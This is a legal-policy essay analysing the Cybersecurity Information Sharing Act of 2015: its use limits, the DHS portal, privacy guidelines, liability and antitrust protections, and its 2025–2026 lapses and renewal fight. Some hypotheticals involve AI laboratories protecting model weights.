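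The official explanations do not settle the matter. The U.S. Congress's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* only lists the topics that section 1507 covers. The Senate committee's report includes the two clauses in a list of 19 but does not explain how they fit together. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Final Guidelines* (2022) restrict agencies' use of indicators to the listed purposes, but also provide that the guidelines do not affect authorized law-enforcement or intelligence activities. Their wording is broader than the statute's in one respect. Paragraph (c)(3) preserves agencies' authority to protect secrets and national security, whereas the guidelines preserve agencies' "applicable authority" in general and mention secrets and national security only as examples.

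A limited search found no court decision on the two clauses. Few cases may raise the question, because the Act gives individuals no right to sue over misuse. It is perhaps most likely to come up in a criminal trial. Subsection (n) of section 1507 allows prosecutors to disclose shared data when other law requires them to, so a defendant might learn that the evidence began as a company's report to DHS.

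### A portal report and a call to the FBI

Suppose hackers break into a freight company by replying to a genuine email conversation and attaching malware. On Monday morning the company submits the malicious email through DHS's web form. The email also contains the earlier conversation, in which a manager offers a customs officer a bribe, but nobody at the company notices the offer. That afternoon the head of security calls the FBI to report the break-in, and on Tuesday she gives an agent a complete copy of the mail server.

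DHS passes Monday's upload to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. Agents may use this copy to find and prosecute the hackers, but on the narrow reading of (c)(2) they may not use it to investigate the bribe.

The telephone call is harder to classify. Subsection (a) preserves it as a report of a crime, and the FBI may use it for any lawful purpose. But if the head of security also gives the FBI the hackers' internet address so that it can warn other freight companies, she is sharing an indicator for a cybersecurity purpose. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice accept that a company can share indicators directly with the FBI under the Act. The regulatory bar then applies, and by its terms the use limit does too. Some of the information in the call may therefore be restricted and the rest unrestricted, and the Act does not require anyone to record which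 is which.

Under the departments' guidance, a company that takes indicators straight to the FBI generally has no immunity from suit for sharing them, unless it has already shared them through DHS or with its regulator and the conversation is about the same threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, however, had written in April 2015 that sharing by telephone, letter or meeting would receive liability protection whether or not the company used the portal first. The freight company is probably protected under either view if the call only describes the threat it reported that morning.

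The copy of the mail server probably falls outside the Act, since most of it describes no threat and the company handed it over to help a criminal investigation. An agent who finds the bribery conversation while searching the copy for malware may open a case, subject to the Constitution and any limits the company placed on its consent. The FBI now has two copies of the conversation, and it may build the bribery case on Tuesday's copy but not on Monday's.

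The order of events matters because an agent who reads about the bribe in Monday's upload and then searches the server for it has used restricted data to investigate an unlisted crime. This would be another case of parallel construction, and the Act has no rule that excludes evidence obtained this way. The required count of prosecutions might also miss the case. An honest agency would need to record who read which copy, and when, to show that it had kept the two copies apart.

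Even if the company had never called, the FBI could have sought the server with a warrant or a grand jury subpoena, as long as its grounds did not come from a forbidden use of the upload. The Act's ban on compelled sharing would not prevent this, because it only stops agencies from using the Act itself as authority to demand information.

### Why Congress left other channels open

Congress had good reason to restrict the copy sent to DHS and not the facts in it. If reporting facts to DHS put them off limits, a company could hide evidence by uploading it. The freight company's manager, hearing that agents were asking about bribes, could send DHS his mailbox along with a piece of malware and claim that nobody could use the contents against him. An investigation already under way could also collapse because a company happened to report the same facts. According to the U.S. Congress statement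 on the final law, the DHS process does not prohibit otherwise lawful disclosures about crimes and federal investigations, or disclosures that a statute or contract requires.

Some senators wanted to make it even easier for companies to go to federal law enforcement. An amendment from Senator Tom Cotton, pending on October 27, would have exempted communications with the FBI or the Secret Service about cyber threats from the DHS process (Congressional Record, 2015). An index entry in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* describes a proposal to give businesses liability protection for sharing with either agency. The enacted law has no such exception. Companies may still go straight to the FBI, but immunity gives them a reason to use DHS, where the use limit more clearly applies.

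How much the use limit protects a company depends on what the government can learn through these other channels. It protects a company most when the company volunteers a detail no agency would otherwise have found, and much less when the company must report the same intrusion to a regulator or needs investigators to examine its machines. An AI laboratory that called in the FBI after a theft of model weights would get less protection, because agents would learn far more from its servers and staff than from the indicators it sent to DHS.

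### Stricter terms by contract

A company can try to close some of these gaps by agreement. Subsection (g) preserves future contracts as well as existing ones, so an agency may promise to do less with a company's information than the Act or other law allows. The company needs that promise because it cannot bind an agency just by attaching conditions to the data. Section 1503 of the U.S. Code requires companies and other non-federal recipients to obey the sender's lawful restrictions, but does not require federal agencies to do so.

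Congress expected some companies to negotiate the terms on which they share information. The same spending law allowed DHS's cybersecurity center to make voluntary sharing agreements, and the law's explanatory statement mentions both standard and negotiated ones. The freight company could offer the FBI a copy of its mail server on written terms that agents search it only for evidence of the intrusion, delete it after 90 days and send none of it to other agencies. The terms could also cover conversations with staff and whatever agents see while working on the company's network, much of which falls outside the use limit.

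The FBI would probably refuse to promise that it would ignore evidence of an unrelated crime. A promise from the FBI might not bind another agency that obtained the same data elsewhere, and a contract would not release the company from a mandatory report. An agency that promised to keep an indicator to itself might also have to break either the promise or the Act's procedures, because section 1504 requires agencies to pass indicators to all seven appropriate federal entities, as quickly as practicable even when the company did not use the portal. The parties could avoid this conflict by treating the exchange as outside the Act, but the company would then lose the regulatory bar and its immunity unless it could get equivalent protection elsewhere.

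Subsection (g) also preserves contracts that favor the government, such as one that requires a defense contractor to provide data after an intrusion. The wording of such agreements is important. In his 2015 dissent in the Senate committee's report, Ron Wyden objected to a secret Justice Department opinion that interpreted common commercial service agreements in a way inconsistent with the public's understanding of the law. A senior department lawyer had testified that she would not rely on it, but Wyden feared that other officials might.

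One advantage of a contract over the Act is that it can stay in force after the Act lapses. After the first lapse, in 2025, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised companies to revisit their information-sharing agreements because sharing remained lawful but carried more legal risk.

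## The federal portal and the privacy guidelines

A company that does not negotiate its own terms relies on the standard ones, which are the rules for the DHS portal and a set of privacy guidelines for the agencies that receive the data.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service emails an engineer who maintains the machines that store an AI laboratory's model weights. The sender poses as the engineer's hospital, mentions a recent operation and attaches a file that installs malware, which exploits a flaw in the laboratory's backup software. The security team catches the malware in time and decides to warn the government.

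### From the laboratory to the agencies

Before sharing an indicator, the laboratory must review it and remove any information it knows at that time to be personal information about a specific individual, or to identify one, unless that information is directly related to a cybersecurity threat (section 1503). The laboratory can do this by hand or with software configured for the purpose. The Act does not define "personal information".

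The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice (DOJ) use a phishing email as their main example. The sender's address, subject line, text, malicious link and attached files normally describe the threat, so they may be shared even if some of them are personal. The recipient's name and address usually have to be removed, so the laboratory could write "an engineer who manages storage" instead of the name. It should probably also cut the details of the surgery and say only that the email referred to the recipient's medical care. But if the spies had taken over the engineer's account and used it to attack other companies, the laboratory could share the exact address, because those companies could not block the attack without it.

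It is less clear what the laboratory must "know". Section 1503 applies the word to whether the information is personal, while whether it relates to a threat seems to be a question of fact. In 2016, CDT read the duty more loosely, as allowing a company to share personal details unless it knows they are unrelated to a threat. Guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice uses both versions. The difference would matter if the laboratory left in the engineer's phone number because it wrongly believed the number would help identify the attacker. That would break the rule on the first reading but not on the second. On either reading, a laboratory that reviews the file and honestly overlooks the number has complied, which is why CDT warned of "willful blindness".

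The duty does not expressly cover defensive measures. If the laboratory shares a filter that blocks the spies' emails, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice only encourage it to check for personal details, unless the filter itself contains an indicator.

The laboratory can then submit the indicator through a web form, by email or through AIS. Joining AIS is free, but according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, a company must agree to terms of use, install compatible software, obtain a digital certificate, sign an interconnection agreement and give CISA its internet address. The standard fields in AIS leave less room for stray personal details than an ordinary email does.

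The laboratory also chooses markings that travel with the indicator. One set, the Traffic Light Protocol, uses colors to show how widely recipients may share the information. Another records whether the laboratory consents to having its name shared with other agencies or with all AIS participants. CISA needs that consent before it can identify the laboratory to other agencies, according to the DHS inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

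Next, DHS filters the submission. As CDT described the process in 2016, software looks for personal information not directly related to the threat and can refer doubtful fields to a human reviewer. A person always checks the few fields where software cannot control the risk. DHS removes any unrelated personal information the reviewer finds and sends on the cleaned version. DHS and DOJ's *Interim Procedures Related to the Receipt of Cyber Threat Indicators* (2016) refer to changing or delaying "a portion" of an indicator, which suggests that the rest can go ahead during the review.

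Congress limited how much checking DHS may do. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, the heads of the appropriate federal entities must unanimously agree to any control that could delay or change an indicator on the real-time route. DHS must apply the control before any of those entities keeps or uses the data, and the control must affect all of them equally. The Defense Department therefore cannot get a raw copy while the Commerce Department waits for a clean one. But if DHS wanted a slower and more careful privacy check, any one of the agency heads, such as the Secretary of Defense or the Attorney General, could veto it.

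After an indicator is filtered, the law requires its automatic delivery to all seven appropriate federal entities. Other agencies may receive it too, and it can also be shared outside the government. DHS OIG describes three AIS collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies and other non-federal bodies that have signed a separate agreement. Participants include foreign governments and foreign companies, so the laboratory's choice of markings matters a good deal.

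In practice, delivery is less uniform than the statute requires. The NSA received data through AIS in 2023 and 2024, but the Treasury's security center used an outside aggregator and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence obtained its indicators manually, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The intelligence community's inspector general compiled the report from audits at all seven agencies.

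### Why the data enters through a civilian department

Given the worries about surveillance after Snowden's disclosures, the Act made DHS, a civilian department, the entry point for companies' reports. Congress could have let companies send them straight to the NSA, which specializes in foreign hackers.

The President may add a second portal at another of the appropriate federal entities, but the U.S. Code explicitly excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. The President must give Congress at least 30 days' notice and certify that the second portal is necessary for a full, effective and secure system and fits the chosen agency's mission. The same privacy rules would apply to it. The exclusion only partly addresses the concern behind it, because the President could still choose the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence,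 whose director oversees the intelligence agencies.

The separation has some benefits for the laboratory. DHS removes unrelated personal information before the NSA sees the indicator. The laboratory deals with CISA, so using the portal does not give the NSA a standing connection to the laboratory's systems or regular contact with its security staff. If the laboratory withholds consent, the markings should not reveal its name to the NSA. A single entry point also makes it easier for auditors to count and sample what companies send.

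But the NSA still receives the indicator, in the same version and at the same time as the Commerce Department, and may use it for the same purposes. DHS does not ask why the NSA wants an indicator and cannot withhold one because it suspects misuse. The filter also leaves in the information that an intelligence agency might value most. The flaw in the laboratory's backup software is not personal information, so DHS would pass it on intact, and only the use limit would then stop the NSA from using it to break into a foreign trade ministry.

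The exclusion also applies only to running a portal. A company may still share an indicator directly with the NSA, though generally without immunity from suit.

### What the guidelines must contain and what they provide

Section 1504(b)(3) of the U.S. Code sets out what the privacy guidelines must do, "consistent with the need to protect information systems". They must:

- limit the effect of the government's activities under the Act on privacy and civil liberties
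- limit the receipt, retention, use and spread of indicators that contain personal information, partly by setting "specific limitations" on how long agencies may keep an indicator
- establish a process for the timely destruction of personal information that an agency knows is not directly related to an authorized use
- require safeguards against unauthorized access, with sanctions for officials who violate them
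- govern agencies' handling of indicators in line with the fair information practice principles, a standard set of privacy principles that includes transparency and data minimization
- provide for notices when an agency finds that something it received is not an indicator
- protect the confidentiality of personal information as far as practicable, and make sure recipients know that they may use it only for authorized purposes
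- include any steps needed to protect classified information

The 2022 edition sets out working rules for meeting these requirements. According to DHS OIG, CISA and DOJ updated the guidelines in April 2025, but neither its audit nor the joint report by IC OIG describes the changes, so some details of the 2022 rules may be out of date. Four of the seven agencies told auditors that they rely on their own policies instead.

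The 2022 edition of the privacy guidelines sets no retention period in days or years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice leave each agency to set its own period in a records schedule, which sets when each type of record is to be destroyed. The schedule should suit the agency's "operational needs" and mission. The guidelines cite two DHS schedules as examples but do not give their retention periods. It is doubtful that leaving the period to each agency satisfies the statute, which calls for guidelines that establish specific limits. Because the periods can differ, the Defense Department could keep the laboratory's indicator much longer than the Commerce Department does.

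**Destruction and onward sharing.** An agency need not delete personal information that is directly related to any authorized use. Before sending an indicator to somebody else, however, it must remove known personal information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity *threat*. Suppose the engineer's name gets past the filter and is useful in a trade-secret investigation but irrelevant to the malware. The FBI could keep the name, but it would have to remove it before passing the indicator on.

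For this review, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice treat an agency as knowing that information is personal if the agency has "reason to know" it is. An official could not easily claim to have missed a full name in an email address. But agencies that receive data through AIS may assume that DHS has already removed the unrelated personal information it knew about, so they may not look very hard for anything DHS missed.

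The privacy guidelines require agencies to control which employees can see indicators that contain personal information, to train those employees, and to follow the general federal rules on information security. Agencies must also consider keeping the data separate from other records, but they do not have to do so.

**Notices of error.** If the FBI finds an unrelated page from the engineer's medical record in the laboratory's file, it should tell CISA as soon as practicable. CISA then notifies the laboratory and everyone else who received the file, and sends out a corrected version. Recipients must replace the original and delete the error "to the maximum extent practicable".

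The engineer may never learn that a federal agency shared their information in violation of the Act. Section 1502 of the U.S. Code requires a separate notice to the person affected, but only if that person is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. An engineer on a temporary work visa has no right to one. Even a citizen gets no notice if the agency cannot identify them from the file.

An official who breaks the privacy guidelines faces whatever penalties the agency's policy on misuse of government computers provides. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice list the common ones as remedial training, loss of access to information, loss of a security clearance, and dismissal. The guidelines do not provide for fines, compensation, or any penalty for the agency itself. Each agency disciplines its own staff, so an official who misused an indicator on a superior's instructions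 would have little to fear.

### Criticism of the 2016 guidelines and later changes

CDT called the final 2016 guidance a mixed bag. It welcomed the human review at DHS and a change for other agencies that receive indicators outside the real-time system. The interim procedures had allowed those agencies only "minimal" delay to remove personal information, and the final version dropped that restriction. CDT would have preferred to require agencies to remove the information.

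The final guidelines of June 2016 added language about operational needs that was not in the interim version from February. One of CDT's main complaints concerned this language, which it worried would make indefinite retention easier.

It also thought the rules on notice were too weak. A person whose information *is* directly related to a threat gets no notice, because the departments consider individual participation "counter to the utility" of an indicator. CDT doubted this, since telling the recipient of a phishing email that a company had given it to the government would not obviously make the attacker harder to find. It also objected to limiting notices to U.S. citizens and permanent residents, since much of the data would probably come from around the world.

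The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must review the guidelines at least every two years. The table shows the editions so far.

| Edition | Issued | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | February 2016 | First version |
| Final | June 2016 | Added the paragraph tying retention to operational needs |
| 2018 | June 2018 | Allowed agencies to add their own rules, provided these do not weaken the guidelines; dropped a promise of regular DHS reports to agencies on which fields it had accepted |
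| 2020 | January 2021 | Clarified that agencies may share personal information that is directly related to a threat; reordered the text |
| 2022 | November 2022 | Moved footnotes, corrected links and made small edits |
| 2025 | April 2025 | Not described in the inspectors general's reports |

The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice called the changes in the 2018, 2020 and 2022 editions minor, and none of them met CDT's main objections. In 2022 the retention paragraph still referred to operational needs, the limits on notice remained, and the list of permitted uses was no narrower. The guidelines' copy of that list wrongly places the fraud and computer-crime provisions in title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, instead of title 18. The error has no legal effect, but it suggests that the agencies did not check the passage closely.

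The departments could have fixed some of these problems themselves, for example by setting a maximum retention period or telling agencies to notify phishing victims whose details they received. Other problems come from the statute, and the guidelines cannot override its list of permitted uses or its "knows" standard for companies.

The separate guidance for companies lists kinds of information that privacy laws protect and that are unlikely to relate to a threat. CDT also pointed out that this list left out the Wiretap Act and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limit when companies can disclose the contents of people's messages. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice still did not list either law in 2024, although they told companies to take particular care with messages that users write.

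### People's details and a company's secrets

The guidelines protect only information about specific individuals. If everyone follows the rules, the laboratory's report reaches the agencies without the engineer's name or medical history, but it still shows which backup software protects the model weights, what is wrong with that software, and how far the intruder got. The guidelines do not require an agency to delete those details on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive or would help somebody take control of the laboratory's models.

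Section 1504 of the U.S. Code also preserves trade-secret protection and lets a company designate an indicator as its commercial, financial and proprietary information. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice tell agencies to respect and preserve a company's markings when they pass data on. These measures help keep the information from competitors and the public, but they do not prevent officials at the seven agencies from reading it. An agency may keep the information as long as its records schedule and the list of permitted uses allow.

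Withholding the laboratory's name may not help much either. Few companies train the most advanced AI models, so an analyst who read about an attack on a very large store of model weights could probably guess which company sent the report. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice also accept that a victim's identity can be part of an indicator if others need it to recognize the next attack.

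An official might use the report to press the laboratory for access to its models, perhaps by hinting that an agency could disclose the weakness. The privacy guidelines' rules on deletion, notice and personal data would not cover that conduct. Only their list of permitted uses, copied from the statute, would apply, and the official's own agency would decide on any punishment.

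## Liability protection, the expiry date and the lapses

A company that shares information despite the risk of misuse gets legal protection against lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure of what it shared. Each protection has its own conditions, and all of them depend on a law that keeps expiring.

### Protection from lawsuits

The permissions that section 1503 of the U.S. Code gives companies apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If an email provider shares a customer's message because it carried malware, the customer cannot win a lawsuit just by showing that a privacy law would normally forbid the disclosure. But the provider might still spend years and a great deal of money defending itself. Section 1505 therefore requires courts to dismiss "promptly" any suit against a private entity for monitoring, or for sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures,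 if the entity acted in accordance with the Act.

The words "in accordance with" make dismissal depend on the Act's rules about purpose, consent, content and personal information. A company must also use a security control to keep outsiders from accessing what it shares or receives. A customer who wants to avoid dismissal of her suit will try to show that the company broke one of these rules, for example that it knew the file contained her medical details. The Act does not specify who must prove what, so dismissal may take time if the facts are disputed.

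The protection covers liability for monitoring and sharing, but not for the break-in itself. If thieves steal a hospital's patient records, the patients may still sue the hospital for poor security, even if it promptly warned the government.

The liability protection also does not cover the operation of defensive measures, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out. If a company's new filter wrongly blocks a supplier's orders for a week, the supplier can sue over the lost business. The company must then rely on its authorization under section 1503 and is not entitled to prompt dismissal. The Congressional Research Service lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities with liability protection, but WilmerHale's reading fits the text better, since section 1505 mentions only monitoring, sharing and receipt.

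It is less clear whether the protection covers breach of contract. Suppose a cloud company has promised a customer never to disclose its data, and then shares an indicator taken from that customer's traffic. Section 1505 bars any "cause of action" over the sharing, which would normally include a claim for breach of contract. But under section 1507, nothing in the Act supersedes a contract. The company would argue that its promise still exists but that no court may hear a suit over it. The customer would reply that making a promise unenforceable amounts to superseding it. A cautious company would avoid this dispute by writing an exception for threat information into its customer agreements.

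The Act does not require a company that receives a warning to act on it or pass it on, and it does not make a company liable for choosing not to take part in sharing. Without these rules, a lawyer might advise a company to refuse warnings, because each one it failed to act on could lead to a lawsuit. The rules do not remove duties under other law, so a court hearing an ordinary negligence case might still ask why a company ignored a warning about the flaw that the attackers used.

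The Act also overrides state laws that restrict or expressly regulate what it authorizes, except those on police practices. Otherwise, a company with customers in fifty states would have to check fifty sets of privacy rules before sending an urgent warning. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, describes this override and the "notwithstanding" wording as critical to companies' willingness to share.

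### Antitrust, public records and privilege

Competitors who meet to exchange information risk being accused of fixing prices or dividing up a market. Section 1503 exempts private entities from the antitrust laws when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange indicators or defensive measures or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. This exemption is broader than section 1505's protection from lawsuits because it covers assistance as well as information. Two AI laboratories could lend each other engineers during an intrusion without violating antitrust law, but if a borrowed engineer deleted data by mistake, section 1505 would not stop a suit over the damage.

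The exemption does not cover price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The laboratories could tell each other that a supplier's backup software has a dangerous flaw, but if they agreed to stop buying from that supplier, a court might call the agreement a boycott, even if security was their only motive. Each laboratory would be safer deciding for itself whether to stop buying.

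Section 1504, as published on the government's GovInfo site, exempts indicators and defensive measures shared with the federal government from federal, state, tribal and local public-records laws. Agencies must withhold them "without discretion", so an official may not choose to release a company's report to a journalist under those laws. Section 1503 has a similar exemption for information shared by or with a state, tribal or local government.

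Sharing with the federal government also does not waive any legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Companies often investigate a break-in through their lawyers so that opponents in later lawsuits cannot obtain the findings, and showing those findings to an outsider normally risks losing the privilege. Under the Act, a company can send DHS an indicator from its lawyers' investigation without that risk. But the rule covers only information provided to the federal government, so the company's lawyers may prefer that it send the indicator to DHS and let DHS warn others, rather than send it to a competitor directly.

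The Act also exempts the sharing of indicators and defensive measures from agency rules on ex parte communications, which are private contacts between one party to a pending matter and the official who will decide it. Agencies often forbid these contacts or require officials to put them on the public record. Because of the exemption, a telephone company with a license application pending can warn the official handling it about an attack without breaking those rules.

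### What a company loses by taking another route

A company can get a suit over sharing with the federal government dismissed only if it shared in a way "consistent with" the DHS process. It does not need to use a portal when it shares with another company. The table compares three ways of sending an indicator to the government. It follows DHS and the Justice Department, which read the Act as allowing a company to share directly with the FBI.

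| Protection | DHS portal, following the Act | Email straight to the FBI, otherwise following the Act | Sharing that breaks the Act's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt dismissal of suits over the sharing | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Authorization despite other laws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Yes | Yes | Not under the Act |
| Privilege and trade secrets preserved | Yes | Yes | Not under the Act |
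| Use limit and regulatory bar | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

A company that emails the FBI therefore keeps most of the Act's protections. It loses the one that would end a lawsuit most quickly, but it can still argue that section 1503 authorized what it did.

Telephone calls may carry less liability risk than emails. The provision that makes DHS the government's point of entry covers only electronic mail or media, web forms and automated systems. A call to the FBI uses none of these, so it is arguably consistent with the DHS process even though it bypasses DHS. This supports the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's view that sharing by telephone is protected, over the narrower view in the departments' guidance. The result would be odd, because a call leaves a much poorer record than an email does of what the company shared and what limits apply to it.

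### The ban on compelled sharing

Section 1507 also contains an "anti-tasking restriction". Nothing in the Act permits a federal agency to require a company to provide information. Nor does the Act permit an agency to withhold its own indicators until a company provides some, or to make a grant, contract or purchase conditional on a company providing indicators.

This does not forbid pressure that has another legal basis, such as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires certain companies to report incidents and ransom payments. The passages on withheld warnings and contracts also mention only indicators. Neither would cover an agency that offered an AI laboratory a warning in exchange for access to the laboratory's models, because the agency would not be asking for an indicator. The Act would not authorize the trade, but it would not clearly prohibit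 it.

A company also has no right to receive anything in return for the information it sends. Under section 1503, sharing information with one company does not give that company or any other a right to similar information. Companies and the government therefore have no enforceable agreement to exchange warnings, and each shares when it chooses.

The Congressional Research Service lists compulsory sharing among Congress's options for renewing the Act, and suggests that a mandate might apply to cloud providers, cybersecurity firms or operators of critical infrastructure. A mandate would give the government a fuller picture of attacks, but it would remove a safeguard that the rest of the Act relies on. A company that distrusts the use limit can now leave out a sensitive detail or send nothing.

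### Two lapses and four end dates

According to Lawfare (2025), Congress gave the Act a ten-year term because serious concerns about its authorities left members unwilling to make them permanent. The term ended on September 30, 2025, just before the government shut down for lack of funding. Since then Congress has renewed the Act only through spending laws.

| Period | Status at the time | What happened |
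|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | The original term ended |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | The spending law that ended the shutdown revived the Act |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | The spending law's extension ran out during another partial shutdown |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | The annual appropriations law renewed the Act |
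| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | A stopgap spending law extended the Act again |

DWT, another law firm, gives the dates of the two lapses in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), and Defense One gives the latest end date.

By November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A new stopgap would probably extend the Act, as earlier ones did, but Congress would have to include a provision doing so.

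Trapnell notes that DHS went without its regular funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026. The Act was in force throughout, so companies had full legal protection for sharing information with a department that was partly shut down.

### Data shared before an expiry and during a gap

Under the survival clause in section 1510, the Act continues to apply to authorized actions that took place before it expired and to the information obtained through them. The clause therefore preserves the company's protections and the limits on the government.

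Suppose a chipmaker sent DHS an indicator on September 29, 2025, the day before the original term ended. A customer's lawsuit over the sharing, filed in October, would still face dismissal. The FBI would still have to keep to the list of permitted uses, no regulator could use the indicator to punish the chipmaker for lawful conduct, and a journalist could not obtain it through a public-records request. Without the clause, an agency could have waited until the expiry date and then used the information it held for any purpose.

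Suppose the chipmaker sent a second indicator on October 7, during the lapse. The Act did not authorize sharing then, so the survival clause would not apply. Mayer Brown (2025) explained that expiry did not necessarily rule out such sharing, but the chipmaker would have had to rely on the general laws that made companies cautious before 2015. The Act's restrictions on government use would not have applied either, so unless a contract or another law prevented it, an agency could have used the October indicator to regulate the chipmaker or investigate its staff for any crime.

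If another company received the first indicator in September and forwarded it in October, it was protected for receiving the indicator but not for forwarding it. If a federal agency got a fresh copy during the lapse, it could say that it was using the October copy and not the restricted one from September, much as the FBI could with two copies of the freight company's emails.

Congress later fixed at least part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025), the November 2025 law restored the legal protections without amending the Act's provisions, which left it unclear whether the law covered the previous six weeks. The February 2026 law changed the end date in section 1510 from September 30, 2025 to September 30, 2026. In the legal database Lexaris' copy of the section, *6 USC 1510*, the Act's period now runs without a break from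 December 18, 2015. Wiley's article accordingly describes the renewal as retroactive.

On that reading, the chipmaker's October indicator has the same status as the September one. Section 1505 supports it by providing that no covered suit shall "lie or be maintained", which seems to include a suit filed during the gap. But courts usually want a clear statement before they apply a law to past events, and a changed date is less explicit than a sentence about retroactive protection. Still, a judge who rejected the retroactive reading would have to find a gap in a period that the statute describes as continuous.

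Even full retroactive protection cannot recall a document that an agency released in October, undo an investigation that began from unrestricted data, or produce a warning that a company decided not to send. On October 7, when the chipmaker had to decide whether to send a warning, it could only guess whether Congress would backdate the renewal.

Companies will be in the same position again if the Act expires on December 11, 2026. Everything they shared up to then should keep its protection, probably including what they shared in the earlier gaps. An indicator sent on December 12 would have no protection unless Congress acted again. An AI laboratory that discovered spies in its network that day would have to choose between warning the government without the Act's protections and waiting for a spending bill to restore them.

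### How sharing changed during the lapses

The evidence is almost entirely testimony from people who run or represent sharing organizations. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that sharing slowed in the 2025 lapse but did not collapse. It relies on two accounts. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing group, reported that companies were less willing to give threat information to the federal government and that less seemed to be coming back from the FBI, DHS and CISA. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported that companies were involving lawyers in more of their discussions before sharing.

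Health-ISAC's members had less reason to stop sharing with each other. Two weeks before the lapse, the group's security officer promised that sharing among members would continue whether or not Congress extended the Act (Weiss 2025, in *A Looming Deadline*). This fits with sharing having slowed mainly between companies and the government, where there was already more distrust.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership group for companies that share threat intelligence, saw less effect. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. His account deserves some weight because he supports renewal and so had a reason to describe a larger effect. But his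 members joined the alliance to share intelligence, so they are probably among the last companies that would stop.

None of these accounts includes a count of indicators before, during and after a lapse. A useful measurement would compare companies' submissions each month with those in the same months of earlier years. Total AIS traffic would not be enough, because it could stay almost the same even if companies stopped contributing. Most of the indicators that AIS distributes come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

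Even good figures would not easily show whether a drop in warnings to hospitals in October 2025 was due to the lapse in the law, the government shutdown or CISA's reduced budget. The first lapse coincided with the shutdown, which could by itself explain why federal warnings slowed. Healthcare Facilities Today's *CISA Lapse Amid Government Shutdown Raises Concerns for Healthcare Cybersecurity* discusses the two together, and its interview with the same Health-ISAC officer mentions both a possible lapse in federal services and slower warnings. Daniel also said that CISA had been sending fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to reduced staff and money.

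Supporters also point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. Wiley's article credits the Act with enabling a stronger response and cites a speech in which a senior FBI official, Brett Leatherman, thanked the industry for "inviting FBI technical teams in". This shows that cooperation was valuable, but not how much of it was due to the Act. Leatherman was describing companies letting investigators into their networks, which goes well beyond sending indicators. He gave the speech on October 16, 2025, during the first lapse.

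The lapses are a poor test of what permanent expiry would do. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act's explicit authorizations, technical assistance between companies and even the market for outside cybersecurity services might collapse. Nobody reported such a collapse in 2025, but companies had good reason to expect that Congress would soon revive the law, and few would end a working arrangement over a six-week gap.

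### The dispute over renewal

Most people involved want the Act renewed. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government "from trying to restrict speech", for example by sending the FBI to threaten a social media company. He particularly objects to CISA's efforts under President Joe Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech and said it had ended, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

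Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. Peters has a good argument, because the Act does not authorize anybody to ask a platform to remove a post, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes activity that the First Amendment protects. If the Act lapsed for good, officials could still call platforms. But Paul's worry has some basis. A company that depends on an agency for warnings may find it hard to refuse that agency a favor on another subject, and the Act's ban on compelled sharing covers only information. A renewal bill certain of wide support is also an obvious place to seek a new restriction, though the delay hurts companies and their customers.

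Peters has introduced two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One changes only the expiry date. The other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have made the liability protections retroactive and renamed the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. In 2025, Paul canceled a committee session at which Peters had expected members to consider renewal.

In the House, the Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would also extend the Act through 2035, make some changes and give it another new name. The full House has not voted on it. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal too, but DWT's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reported resistance from some members of Congress. Starks reports that senior administration officials have since pressed for a straightforward extension,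 even though the administration shares Paul's criticism of CISA's earlier work on disinformation.

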